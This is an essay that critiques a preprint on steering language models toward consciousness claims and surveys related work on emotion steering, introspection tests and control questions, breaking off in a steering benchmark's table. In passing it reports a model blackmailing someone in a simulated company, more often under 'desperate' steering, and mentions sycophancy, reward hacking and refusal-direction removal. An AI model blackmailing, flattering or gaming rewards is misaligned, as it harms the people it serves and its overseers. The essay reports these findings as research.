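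The unmodified models' average is close to people's ratings partly because Llama's high ratings cancel out the Gemma models' low ones. Individually, the unmodified models differ from people by an average of 1.9 to 2.4 points over the four categories, and the steered models by 3.4 to 4.0. Steering therefore moved every model further from people, but by less than it widened the gap between the models' combined average and people, which grew from 0.6 to 3.8. Removal moved Llama further from people (from 2.4 to 3.1) but brought both Gemma models closer (from 1.9 to 1.6 and from 2.2 to 1.0).

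Removal also raised the rating of the model's own consciousness by 5.68 points in Gemma-2-2B and by 0.15 in Gemma-2-9B, so the reported average rise of 2.3 points is not close to the result for either model.

Averaging across models also affects a more ambitious claim. Kim and colleagues found no significant difference between how the models rate their own minds and how they rate chatbots, which they suggest points to some self-referential processing. But after removal, Gemma-2-2B rated itself about 3.0 points above chatbots (averaging its five self-ratings) and Gemma-2-9B rated itself about 1.3 points below them, so the two differences largely cancel in the average.

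The preprint also says that steering has the same effects as removal, but roughly twice as large. But in Gemma-2-2B, removal raised the model's rating of its own consciousness slightly more than steering did, and in Llama-3-8B, removal changed belief in God more than steering did.

In all three models, the category averages were closer together under steering. The gap between a model's highest and lowest averages fell from 2.07 to 0.44 in Llama-3-8B, from 5.89 to 1.45 in Gemma-2-2B and from 7.71 to 1.19 in Gemma-2-9B. Across the three models, the fifteen category averages ranged from 0.01 to 7.72 before steering and from 6.02 to 8.04 under it.

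### How much a coin flip would gain

The claim that steering makes answers more human-like rests mainly on the General Social Survey, where the KL divergence between the models' answers and people's answers fell in all five subject areas. Some of that drop could come from the models becoming less certain.

The question on life after death shows how large this effect can be. On the scale from −1 to +1, the unmodified models averaged −0.73, the models without the refusal direction −0.07, the steered models +0.53 and people +0.61. If yes scores +1 and no scores −1, a score s corresponds to a yes-share of (s + 1)/2. For the unmodified models that is (−0.73 + 1)/2 = 0.135, and their divergence from people is

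0.805 ln(0.805/0.135) + 0.195 ln(0.195/0.865) ≈ 1.15

Applying the same calculation to the other conditions and to a coin flip gives these values. They are not in the preprint, and the calculation omits the preprint's smoothing step.

| Who answers | Share saying yes | Divergence from people |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models | 13.5% | 1.15 |
| Refusal direction removed | 46.5% | 0.24 |
| Coin flip | 50% | 0.20 |
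| Consciousness vector added | 76.5% | 0.005 |
| People | 80.5% | 0 |

Answering by coin flip would achieve 83% of the improvement that steering achieved, without reflecting any view on the afterlife. Removal did slightly worse than coin flipping, yet it counts as a large move toward people's answers.

Steering changed which answer the models favoured on this question, so it did more than flatten their answers. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) models how language models answer multiple-choice tests, giving each one a "sharpness" setting that concentrates or spreads its probabilities without changing their order. Lowering the sharpness of a model that leans toward no can bring it to 50% yes but not past it. The other two example items in the preprint also moved away from the middle. Belief in God went from +0.03 to +0.52, and the sense of control over one's life from +0.10 to +0.46.

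However, those are three of 95 items, and Kim and colleagues do not report how many other answers changed sides. If they published the divergence of a uniform answer for each item alongside that of the steered answer, readers could see how much of the pooled gain of 0.83 required the answers to lean a particular way.

Matching people item by item is also limited evidence of likeness, because it doesn't show that a model's answers are correlated the way people's are. People who pray daily, for example, are more likely to believe in heaven. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) compared language models with 263 Lithuanian employees on a 68-item workplace survey. They tested 14 "decision models", which return a probability for each answer instead of text. Averaged over respondents, these probabilities came close to the employees' answers on single items. But 33 of 47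 ordinary text-generating models reproduced the correlations between items better than any decision model did.

### An invitation to decline

The prompt for the General Social Survey items may have produced some of the gain, because it allows the model to decline by selecting the neutral option if it has any reservations. The question about life after death offers only yes and no, but other items have a neutral option, and a cautious model might put nearly all its probability there.

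An invented example shows how this would affect the score. Suppose people spread their answers over five options as 30%, 35%, 15%, 15% and 5%, with the neutral option in the middle. A model that puts 94% on the neutral option and 1.5% on each of the others has a divergence of 2.13. If an edit makes it ignore the invitation and choose at random, the divergence falls to 0.16, because its answers are now distributed much more like people's, even though it hasn't acquired any view.

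A weaker tendency to decline may explain the gain in the "values" area, which was the largest under both edits. Four of the area's five items offer a neutral option, "neither agree nor disagree". It is also the only area where removing the refusal direction produced a larger gain than steering, which fits this explanation. But some of the optimism items also offer a neutral option, and the gain for hope was much smaller. The unmodified models' probabilities for the neutral option would show whether the explanation is right.

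Whether a model declines to answer can also depend on where the "unknown" option appears. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) moved that option between the first, second and third positions and kept everything else the same. The overall abstention rate changed by less than 3 percentage points, but 7.8% of items switched between an answer and an abstention.

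### Saying yes to everything

Acquiescence is a tendency to agree or choose high ratings regardless of what a question says. Questions with opposite wording, such as those on optimism in the General Social Survey, can reveal it.

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, give a formula for separating it from the trait itself. An answer x on a scale with midpoint m is

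x = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

where θ is the trait, b is the response bias, and k is +1 for a forward-worded item and −1 for a reverse-worded one. If F is the average answer to the forward items and R the average answer to the reverse items, then

- estimated trait = m + (F − R)/2
- estimated bias = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model answers 3 to every optimism item on a scale from 1 to 5, and after steering it averages 4.5 on the forward items and 3.5 on the reverse ones. Using only the forward items, we would estimate that optimism rose by 1.5 points. According to the formulas, it rose by 0.5, from 3 to 3.5, and the other 1 point is bias.

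The questions about minds, the supernatural and God have no reverse-worded items, so they cannot separate a change in view from a general tendency to agree. The General Social Survey items can, because six measure optimism, with three worded in each direction, and at least ten of the 28 items on feelings are reverse-worded. Kim and colleagues list the wording of these items but do not report results separately for the reverse-worded ones.

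The interpretation of the positive shift reported under steering depends on how the reverse-worded items were scored. If agreeing with "All in all, I'm inclined to feel I'm a failure" counts as low self-worth and lowers the score, a positive shift on that item means the model agreed with it less. That is good evidence against acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements whatever they say. If agreeing raises the score, the same shift is evidence for acquiescence. The list of items doesn't give the scoring, which is easy to get wrong. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had to correct the scoring of 13 reverse-worded items in their earlier study, and this changed the ranking of the models.

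The KL results give some indirect evidence that the model did not just start saying yes to everything. Most people presumably disagree that they are failures, so a model that agreed with every item would move away from human answers on items like that. Yes-saying alone would be unlikely to produce a gain of 0.89 across the items on feelings, though it might if the model's answers also became more evenly spread across the options.

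### What other studies find about response bias

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 language models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. People who scored high on forward items, which describe a trait, tended to score low on reverse items, which describe its opposite. The correlations for the five traits ranged from −0.69 to −0.82. Across the models, the correlations were positive, from +0.61 to +0.81. Response bias accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models and 9% to 16% of the variation between people. Five small or mid-sized models gave the same number to every item.

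These figures compare unedited models, so they don't show that steering increases bias within one model. They do show that a set of questions all worded in the same direction is a poor way to survey language models. Meyer and colleagues also found that answers to such sets look highly consistent, with an average correlation of 0.61 between items, but that the consistency falls to near zero on balanced sets. Bias could therefore raise ratings of the self, chatbots and the wind together without any connected view of minds.

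The direction of the bias varies. Meyer and colleagues found models on both sides of neutral, which ordinary acquiescence would not produce. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a lean toward "no" in five models, including larger relatives of those Kim and colleagues used. He asked about legal texts, first with two named answers ("valid" or "void") and then with a yes-or-no question about the first answer. In English, the models said "no" 31% to 203% more often than they had chosen the second named answer. When he asked whether the model disagreed, four of the five still leaned toward "no", although "no" now meant the opposite.

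If the same bias affects questions about the afterlife, the unmodified models' low score may partly reflect a tendency to answer no, and steering could raise the score by weakening that tendency. However, Braun used only legal documents and found no clear pattern in German or Polish.

How researchers extract the answers also matters. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė tested GPT-6 Luna both as a text generator and as a decision model. Its tendency to agree exceeded that of people by 0.53 standard deviations when it wrote its answers and by 1.48 when it returned probabilities. The two versions also differed in prompt and provider, and may not have been the same underlying model, but the result is still a reason for caution about the General Social Survey scores, which come from token probabilities. They also cite earlier work showing that first-token probabilities often disagree with the answer the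 model then writes.

### High numbers and answer order

A preference for high numbers would explain most of the steered ratings. Ratings of minds settled near 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, and ratings of supernatural beliefs settled near 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 3, both about 70% of the way up. If steering had simply flattened the ratings, they would have settled near the middle of each scale, at 5 and 1.5.

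Life after death is the exception, because yes is option 1 and no is option 2. A preference for high numbers would have shifted the answers toward no, while a preference for the first option would have shifted them toward yes. *SCOPE* (2025) found that Llama models tend to choose the first of four options most often, but that preference would have lowered belief in God and vampires, since those scales run from disbelief to belief. Of these simple habits, only a general tendency to affirm things would move all these answers in the direction observed.

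The order of the answer options can have a large effect on a model's survey answers. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the options for a model with about 3.5 billion parameters, and its average answers moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. On the same scale, steering moved ratings of technology by 0.49, supernatural belief by 0.30 and belief in God by only 0.09. Comparing a model's answers before and after an edit cancels out the order effect only if the edit doesn't strengthen or weaken it. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes the size of order effects as well established and their direction as disputed, and recommends varying the order of the options.

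*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) used a related check, keeping the numbers on a rating scale but reversing their labels. Applied to the questions about minds, 0 would mean "very much" and 10 "not at all". If a steered model answered 7 on the original scale because it rates the wind's intentions as high, it should now answer about 3. If it still answers 7, it is favoring high numbers regardless of their labels. Kim and colleagues report no such check. The check would not detect a model that affirms everything, because that model would also switch to low numbers. To detect that, researchers would also need reverse-worded items or unrelated yes-or-no questions.

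The preprint also reports no random-direction control for the survey results. Such a control would repeat the survey with a random vector of the same length. If random vectors also pushed ratings toward 7, the shift would have little to do with consciousness. The preprint's placebo test concerns the angles between directions inside Llama-3-8B, not the survey answers. The missing control matters more because HI-ToM accuracy fell under steering, which suggests that the vector disturbed the models in more general ways.

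### The best case for a real link

The most obvious support for the authors' interpretation is that ratings of human minds stayed flat while the supernatural items rose by different amounts. If steering simply added points to every answer, the ratings of human minds would have risen too, and the supernatural items would all have risen by the same amount.

Both results rule out a constant push, but not a pull toward a fixed level. Such a pull fits the pooled averages for both sets of questions, and it fits the separate models fairly well. In Gemma-2-9B, ratings of humans fell from 7.72 to 6.84 while all other ratings rose. Llama-3-8B fits less neatly because its rating of humans rose by 0.67, though that rating ended close to the model's others.

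The effects of removal are harder to explain as a habit of answering that ignores content. Scores for the Loch Ness monster, telepathy and communicating with the dead all started between 1.23 and 1.27. Steering raised all three by 0.80 to 0.86, but removal raised the monster by only 0.10, telepathy by 0.41 and communicating with the dead by 0.40. Such a habit can't produce such different increases in items with nearly the same starting score, so the effect of removal must depend on what the items are about. This supports a link between the refusal direction and claims about minds or spirits, but it is weaker evidence of a link to consciousness claims, which barely changed in one of the three models.

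Evidence from outside the experiment partly supports the link. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models. A single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation in the models' questionnaire scores. Models high on this dimension tended to endorse items more when human raters, who had not seen the models' answers, judged those items to be more about inner life. Models that differ in their willingness to claim inner experience therefore also tend to differ in many other answers.

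The same models tended to endorse socially desirable items less, and this association was stronger than the one with inner life (standardised coefficients of −0.41 and +0.23). Together, the properties that the raters judged explained 22.1% of the variation in how items related to the dimension. Steered models, by contrast, claimed more inner experience but also more hope, satisfaction and self-worth, which are socially desirable to report. The consciousness vector therefore doesn't seem to simply move a model along the main dimension on which existing models differ.

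### Figures that disagree

Several statements in the preprint conflict with figures elsewhere in it.

| Statement | Conflicting figure |
|---|---|
| Steering brought answers closer to people than removal did in every subject area | On values, removal gained 1.48 and steering 1.42 |
| Every effect had the same direction in all three models, except steering's effect on ratings of humans | Gemma-2-2B's belief in God stayed at 5.00 under both edits |
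| Belief in God runs from 1 to 6 | The printed question has four answers, converted to a scale from 0 to 10 |
| Supernatural answers score 0, 1, 2 or 3 | The methods section scores them 0, 1, 3 or 4 |
| Self-ratings run from 0 to 10 | One list of questions describes them as yes or no, scored 1 or 0 |

The conflict over values is small, and the confidence intervals overlap so much that neither edit clearly did better. The conflict between the two supernatural scales is more serious. The shorter scale scores answers 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the longer one scores them 0, 1, 3 and 4, which adds one point to each answer that says the thing probably or definitely exists. The unmodified models averaged 1.20 on the shorter scale. Answers of "probably" or "definitely" score at least 2 there, so they can make up at most 60% of the total, and the average on the longer scale can be at most 1.80. The supplement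 gives 1.90, so either the two averages come from different runs or at least one is wrong.

None of this reverses the main result, since supernatural belief rose under steering on either scale. But it makes small differences hard to trust, including the rise in belief in God, which is 0.43 points in the main text and 0.37 in the supplement.

### Whether answers predict behaviour

Even a survey free of response bias would measure only what a model says. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether survey answers predict what models do. The researchers gave personality questionnaires to 12 instruction-tuned models, including Llama-3-8B, and then gave them tasks adapted from psychology. In one task, a model answered a moral dilemma, saw a user's opposing opinion, and could change its answer. Other tasks measured risk-taking in a card game, social bias, and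 how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy.

Only about 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the direction found in people, where chance would give 50%. For the largest Qwen model, 82% of associations went in the expected direction, but the smaller Llama and Qwen models were at chance.

Han and colleagues also tried to change the models' personalities by prompting. Telling a model to be agreeable raised its self-reported agreeableness (an estimated effect of 3.95) but had almost no effect on how often it gave in to the user (0.03, p = 0.67). Steering acts on the model's activations and might affect behaviour that prompting does not. But given this result, it is unsafe to assume that a model that rates animal minds 3.5 points higher would also make different decisions about animals.

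## Experiments that add control questions to self-reports

Several studies that steer an emotion, or another part of how a model describes itself, include control questions, which Kim and colleagues' survey lacked. These are questions whose answers should not change because of the edit. If steering a model toward bliss makes it more likely to say that it has feelings, but raises the likelihood of it saying that the Earth is flat by just as much, the first result means little.

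### Steering emotions in two Qwen models

The widest set of controls comes from a non-peer-reviewed 2026 forum post. Its author steered two open models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B, with emotion vectors and then asked them yes-or-no questions about themselves.

The author built the vectors from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about characters who feel one of 171 emotions, without naming the emotion. Each vector is the average activation over one emotion's stories minus the average over all 171 emotions. To reduce differences in topic and style, the author also removed each vector's component along the main patterns of variation in neutral text. The test used ten emotions, five pleasant (such as blissful and serene) and five unpleasant (such as tormented and terrified). The coefficient was a fraction of the activations' length, at most a tenth, so the same coefficient gives the same relative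 push in both models.

The six target questions were whether there is something it is like to be the model, whether it is feeling something now, whether it has genuine desires, whether things can go well or badly for it, whether it has reliable access to its inner states, and whether it is doing well. Another 20 questions were about facts. The correct answer is no for half of these ("Is the Earth flat?") and yes for the other half ("Is the Earth round?").

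The measure uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every token before it converts them into probabilities. For each question, the author took

gap = logit of YES − logit of NO

If the model could answer only YES or NO, its probability of YES would be 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). A gap of −4 corresponds to a 2% chance of YES, and a gap of +3 to a 95% chance. The shift is the gap under steering minus the gap without it, and the effect subtracts whatever happened to the facts:

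effect = average shift on the 6 target questions − average shift on the 20 fact questions

Pleasant emotions had large effects. In the smaller model, bliss, ecstasy and euphoria raised the gap for the questions about "something it is like" and current feelings by about 6 to 8 more than for facts. A rise of 7 multiplies the odds of YES by about 1,100. In the larger model, the gap changed most for the question about desires, by about 13 to 15.

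The unpleasant emotions give better evidence that this was more than a general tendency to say yes, which couldn't raise the gap for one question and lower it for another. In Qwen3-235B, steering toward torment or terror raised the gap for "something it is like" by about 9 to 12 relative to the facts, but lowered the gap for "Are you doing well right now?" by about 5 to 10.

Even so, the overall effect was not statistically significant in either model (p ≈ 0.09 and 0.13). There were only six target questions, and the effect varied widely between them, which makes even a large average uncertain.

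The author ran four more comparisons, and the two models passed different ones.

| Comparison | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Shift on questions about the model but not about experience, as a share of the shift on target questions | about 48% | about 29% |
| Emotions against attitudes such as vindication or skepticism | Emotions clearly moved answers more | No clear difference |
| Emotions against a random vector of equal length | No significant difference | Emotions clearly moved answers more |
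| Emotions against the average of all emotion vectors | Marginal difference | No clear difference |

In the smaller model, steering with a meaningless vector might produce much of the effect. It did much less in the larger model, but there a vector for skepticism may work about as well as one for bliss, so the effect may not be specific to feelings.

The first row comes from four questions: whether the model has a physical body, whether a company created it, whether it is a language model, and whether it can physically taste food. The author names the body question in the smaller model and the taste question in the larger model as exceptions to the generally weaker movement. A human would answer yes to only these two of the four. As the author also suggests, steering toward an intense emotion may make the model write more like a person, since it is usually people who describe themselves as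 blissful or terrified. Fact questions cannot detect such a change because people also know that the Earth is round.

Averaging the facts can also hide a general loss of certainty. Suppose steering only makes a model less certain, halving every gap. Facts that start at −10 and +10 move to −5 and +5, so their average shift is zero. A target question that starts at −8 moves to −4, so the formula gives an effect of +4 that has no link to feelings.

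To check whether steering had made the models less certain, the author plotted each fact question's starting gap against its shift and fitted a line. The line sloped as a loss of certainty predicts, so steering did make the models less certain. But most of the target questions moved toward YES by more than the line predicts for their starting gap, so lost certainty explains only part of the effect.

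The experiment covered one model family and one main layer, and it read the answer from a single token with the models' reasoning switched off. It also included no questions about other minds. The author suggests adding some, such as whether a fish can suffer or whether GPT-4 is conscious, to test whether attributing a feeling to itself makes a model more likely to attribute feelings to others.

### Noticing an inserted concept

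A yes to "Are you feeling something?" is hard to check because nobody knows the right answer. Concept injection avoids this problem. The researcher adds the vector for a known concept and asks the model whether it notices anything, so the answer can be checked against a known change inside the model.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) told each of several Anthropic Claude models that he might insert a thought into its activations and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported a thought before mentioning the inserted concept, and then identified that concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an inserted vector, it never claimed to detect a thought.

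Random vectors were much harder for the model to detect. It detected none until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8 (the main experiments used strength 2), and even then it detected them in only 9 of 100 trials.

Lindsey tested whether the model claims to detect an inserted concept only because the insertion makes it more likely to talk about that concept, and the claim is the easiest way to bring it up. The new prompt gave the model another way to do so by inviting it to discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The detection rate over 50 trials was 18%, about the same as before.

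A vaguer question gave a very different result. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", inserting a concept raised the share of affirmative answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had noticed the concept. Yes-or-no answers alone would have shown reports of unusual experience doubling, but not how few of them seemed to reflect the inserted concept.

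As a control, Lindsey inserted the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no. The rate of yes answers did not rise. This is weaker evidence against a general bias toward yes than it looks, because even a large bias can have little visible effect when the model is confident that the answer is no. If an edit multiplied the odds of yes by ten on every question, a 1 in 10,000 chance of yes would rise to about 1 in 1,000, which hardly anyone would notice, while a 50% chance would rise to 91%.

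*Latent Introspection* (2026) shows that the choice of control question matters. It reports how far inserting a concept shifted the probability of a yes answer on several kinds of question. The shift was less than 0.2 percentage points for questions with an obvious answer and up to 39.1 points for questions about the insertion itself. But it also reached 25.8 points for "confusing" questions, which have a clear answer that the model often gets wrong, and in several conditions it was larger for these than for questions about the insertion. Random noise of equal length had almost no effect, unlike the concept vectors. It is much less clear whether the vectors' effect was specific to reports about the model's own state, and the paper acknowledges that a diffuse disturbance could explain the pattern.

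When a model answers confidently, its underlying probabilities can show a shift that its answers don't. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) tested two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, on 20 yes-or-no questions under steering. Among the questions Qwen normally answered with no, only the one about whether it has a special interest in fruits showed a higher rate of yes, at 22.7%. The paper also found that steering favoured no over yes in the models' underlying probabilities, which counts against a hidden lean toward yes.

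One control test seems to support the opposite of its stated conclusion. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) steered Llama-3.1-8B and compared its answers to "Do you detect an injected thought?" and "Do you believe that 1+1=3?", scoring each by the difference between the log probabilities of Yes and No. Across layers and strengths, the scores for the two questions had a correlation of 0.999, and the score for the arithmetic question averaged −0.006. The paper takes this as proof that the model's Yes answers reflect real detection. But if answers about an inserted thought rise and fall almost exactly with answers about arithmetic, they add almost no information beyond the arithmetic answers. The near-zero average is also a problem, because a model that knows arithmetic should strongly favour No, and this one on average gave Yes and No nearly equal probability.

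It is also unclear how many models can notice inserted concepts. The forum post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* notes that Lindsey's results could reflect a general ability of large trained models, an effect of Anthropic's training, or something peculiar to Anthropic's most advanced models. The post's author tested the first possibility on a model from another company and did not replicate the results.

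### Deception features and truthfulness

Fact questions can also reveal side effects worth studying. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) steered Llama 3.3 70B along directions associated with deception and roleplay, then measured both its claims to be conscious and its truthfulness on other subjects.

The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Each direction is called a feature and has a label, such as "acts of deception and dishonesty", based on the texts in which it is active. A negative coefficient suppresses the feature.

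Berg and colleagues prompted the model to focus on its own focus, then asked whether it was conscious at that moment. In each trial, they picked two to four of the features at random and either suppressed or amplified them together. With 50 trials per setting, the answer was yes in 96% of trials with the features suppressed and 16% with them amplified.

Amplifying roleplay made the models claim to be conscious less often, whereas it should have made them do so more often if those claims were roleplay. Berg and colleagues suggest that the models may instead be playing a role when they deny being conscious.

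The same edits also affected how truthfully the model answered TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It answered truthfully 44% of the time with the features suppressed and 20% of the time with them amplified, and its answers were more truthful with suppression in 28 of the 29 categories that could be compared. Because both settings were steered, the comparison does not show whether suppression made the model more truthful or amplification made it less so. The second is plausible, since pushing a model toward deception should produce false answers.

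Two controls narrow the interpretation:

- Berg and colleagues repeated the edits after three other openings: a task about Roman history, a request for ideas about consciousness, and no opening at all. The model never claimed to be conscious, in 20 trials per condition. If suppressing deception simply exposed what the model would honestly say, some claims should have appeared here too. The claims depend on the prompt at least as much as on the features.
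- They tested whether suppression just loosens the model's safety training, by asking for violent, toxic, sexual, political and self-harm content. With the features suppressed, average scores stayed between 1.00 and 1.35 on a scale from 1 to 5, so the model did not start producing such content. Amplification had some effect, with toxicity at 2.05 and political bias at 1.90, although Berg and colleagues describe the overall pattern as no systematic change.

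Their controls vary the prompt and the topic, but not which features are suppressed. Suppressing unrelated features by the same amount would have shown whether the effect has anything to do with deception. This control matters because the features' labels are open to doubt. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tried to reproduce Anthropic's main results on such features using open tools for Llama 3.1. They reproduced the basic extraction and steering, but concluded that major caution is warranted.

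The truthfulness result is in tension with the vampire ratings. One edit made models claim consciousness and also say that vampires probably exist, while another made a model claim consciousness and endorse fewer misconceptions than it did under the opposite edit. If claiming to be conscious caused the changes in other answers, both edits should have shifted those answers in the same direction. The evidence is only suggestive because the models, prompts and questions all differ, but it fits better with side effects that depend on the researcher's choice of vector than on the claim itself.

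### Steering one feeling and asking about another

Side effects can also occur among feelings. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) studied four (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity), mainly in Llama-3.2-3B.

They say a model introspects on a feeling if its numeric rating of the feeling rises and falls with its activations' position along the matching direction, and if pushing the activations along that direction moves the rating the same way. This definition makes no claim about experience. They built each direction by difference of means, using answers the model gave when told to be, for example, happy or sad.

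The model held 40 ordinary ten-turn conversations with another model playing the user. After each turn, the researchers asked the model to rate a state, such as its happiness, from 0 to 9, and computed the expected score from the token probabilities. They compared this score with activations from the model's previous reply, before it had seen the question. Rank correlations between the two ranged from 0.40 for focus to 0.76 for interest. When the researchers replaced the directions used to read the activations with random ones, the correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.17.

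A correlation between the activations and the ratings could arise without either affecting the other, because a cheerful conversation may raise both. Steering avoids this problem by changing the activations directly, and it moved all four ratings in the expected direction. Raising the steering coefficient from −4 to +4 increased focus by about 3.2 points, interest by 2.0, wellbeing by 1.5 and impulsivity by 0.5.

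However, the researchers used the random directions as a control for the correlations but not for the steering. They also asked the steered model to rate only its own state. Having it also rate the user's happiness would show whether the happiness vector changes only the model's reports about itself or makes everything sound happier.

Martorell and Bianchi also steered along each direction while asking about the others. For these pairs, they mostly report how closely the ratings tracked activations, measured as the share of variation in the ratings that a rising curve can explain. Steering toward focus raised that share for wellbeing from 0.30 at the lowest coefficient to 0.76 at the highest. Steering along impulsivity raised it for interest from 0.55 to 0.72, but only the wellbeing result was clearly significant after correcting for the number of pairs tested. Most pairs showed no reliable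 change.

In both of these pairs, steering one feeling had the side effect of moving the average rating of the other. The overlap between the directions does not predict which pair is affected more strongly. Focus and wellbeing showed the larger gain in tracking, although their directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity that averaged 0.06 in size, compared with 0.43 for impulsivity and interest.

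In other models, the method's results varied by trait. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations accounted for 90% and 93% of the variation in ratings of wellbeing and interest, but ratings of focus tended to move slightly in the opposite direction from the activations. Steering along impulsivity in that model, and along focus in the 1B model, moved the rating the wrong way. Martorell and Bianchi exclude those two cases when they report that average tracking improves with model size, from 0.12 to 0.37 to 0.61, so the trend describes only cases where steering worked.

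### Emotion vectors and conduct

A steered model might report a feeling without acting differently. Similarly, Han and colleagues' prompted models called themselves agreeable but did not give in to users more often. However, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found that steering emotions can change a model's behavior. Their April 2026 paper supplied the method for the Qwen experiment.

Researchers identified 171 emotion concepts in the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) describes a test in a simulated company where the model had an opportunity to blackmail someone, and did so in 22% of runs. Raising the "desperate" vector while suppressing the "calm" one increased the rate to 72%, and steering the other way reduced it to zero. Steering that merely damaged the model would probably not have moved the rate in both directions.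 According to Martorell and Bianchi's summary of the same work, the emotion vectors also influenced the model's preferences, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task properly).

No questionnaire about feelings would have found these side effects. They also show why the wording of an answer is a poor guide to how widely an edit affects the model, since a model can blackmail someone without mentioning desperation.

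Goldenberg and Gross, who study human emotion, doubt that the vectors are emotions. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and it looks different in the brain from one occasion to the next. They think a vector that is the same every time looks more like a learned concept of fear. The distinction makes little difference for side effects, because a model trained on many stories about desperate people may be able to predict what such a person does next from the concept alone.

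### Answers that follow the prompt

A model asked about a change inside it might answer from clues in the prompt. *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), an anonymous workshop submission, argues that an accurate self-report cannot rule this out. A model that reads its own state and a model that reads only the prompt can give the same answers with the same probabilities when the internal state is held fixed. To tell them apart, researchers have to change the internal state while keeping the prompt fixed, and also change the evidence in the prompt while keeping the internal change fixed.

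The paper tests the second half with vectors for joy, anger, fear and calm in Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. First, each model answers questions like "How do you feel right now?" while steered. Then the same model, without steering, sees examples of answers given under, for example, anger steering and predicts what it would say under joy steering. The score is the prediction's word overlap with the anger answer minus its overlap with the joy answer, so a positive score means the examples pulled the prediction toward the wrong emotion.

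| Condition | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | −0.025 | −0.022 | −0.012 |
| Four examples from the wrong emotion | +0.030 | +0.044 | +0.114 |
| Eight examples from the wrong emotion, shuffled | +0.112 | +0.113 | +0.177 |

The pull depended on how the prompt labeled the examples. When the prompt said that they came from a different emotion and should be ignored, the pull was statistically indistinguishable from zero in all three models. When it falsely said that they came from the right emotion, the pull was +0.094 in Gemma, +0.041 in Llama and absent in Qwen.

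The effects are small. Models actually steered toward joy score between −0.75 and −0.96. Going from no examples to four wrong ones moves the score about 6% of that distance in Qwen, 9% in Gemma and 14% in Llama.

The more serious limitation is that the model making the prediction is not steered. Its activations contain no joy vector to detect, so it can base its prediction only on the words in the prompt. Lindsey, Berg and colleagues, and Martorell and Bianchi all question the model whose activations they are changing. Like Kim and colleagues, they also keep the question fixed while they change the activations, which is the first half of the workshop paper's recommendation.

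Opus 4.1 identified inserted concepts in about a fifth of trials when the prompt explained the procedure, and hardly ever when it did not. Llama 3.3 70B claimed to be conscious only after the prompt told it to focus on its own focus. In both cases the edit had a real effect, but the prompt determined whether that effect appeared in the model's reports about itself.

### Choosing better control questions

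Fact questions can rule out the possibility that a steered model says yes to everything, but only if the model is about as unsure of them as it is of the target questions. Most models are too sure of the answer to "Is the Earth flat?" for it to be a good control. Obscure facts would work better, and a researcher could choose ones whose gap between YES and NO before steering matches that of each target question.

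To detect a change of speaker, researchers need to ask questions that a person and a language model would answer differently, such as whether they can taste food. Testing with random vectors can't replace these questions. The Qwen results show that a model can pass a random-vector test and still respond about as much to skepticism as to bliss.

Control questions also can't detect side effects on subjects they don't cover. The questions in these studies cover the model itself, matters of fact or conduct in a test. None tests whether a model steered toward bliss becomes more likely to express belief in God or attribute a mind to the ocean, so a vector that passes every control here could still have the side effects that Kim and colleagues found.

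Kim and colleagues' question about the Loch Ness monster can serve as the control their experiment lacked. The consciousness vector moved that answer by 27% of its scale, more than half as far as it moved the models' ratings of their own minds (49%). In the Qwen experiment, questions about the model's body and maker moved 48% and 29% as far as the target, though they are much closer to the subject of the edit. The comparison is rough because ratings and logits are different units, but it suggests that the consciousness vector was the less specific of the two edits.

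## Benchmark tests of steering across many subjects

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, covers far more subjects. It steers a model toward one goal, such as inventing fewer facts, and then measures the model's behaviour on 18 datasets. These include political opinions, moral dilemmas, flattery and how human the model makes itself sound.

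### What the benchmark steers and measures

In their main experiments, Siu and colleagues steer each of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) toward five goals: suppressing refusal, reducing two kinds of hallucination and reducing two kinds of bias. Suppressing refusal makes a model answer harmful requests it would normally decline. Two of the five steering methods do this by removing the refusal direction, as Kim and colleagues did in their second edit.

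The datasets fall into nine groups, which the benchmark calls perspectives.

| Perspective | What the tests measure |
|---|---|
| Refusal | Whether the model declines harmful requests |
| Intrinsic hallucination | Whether answers stay faithful to a supplied passage |
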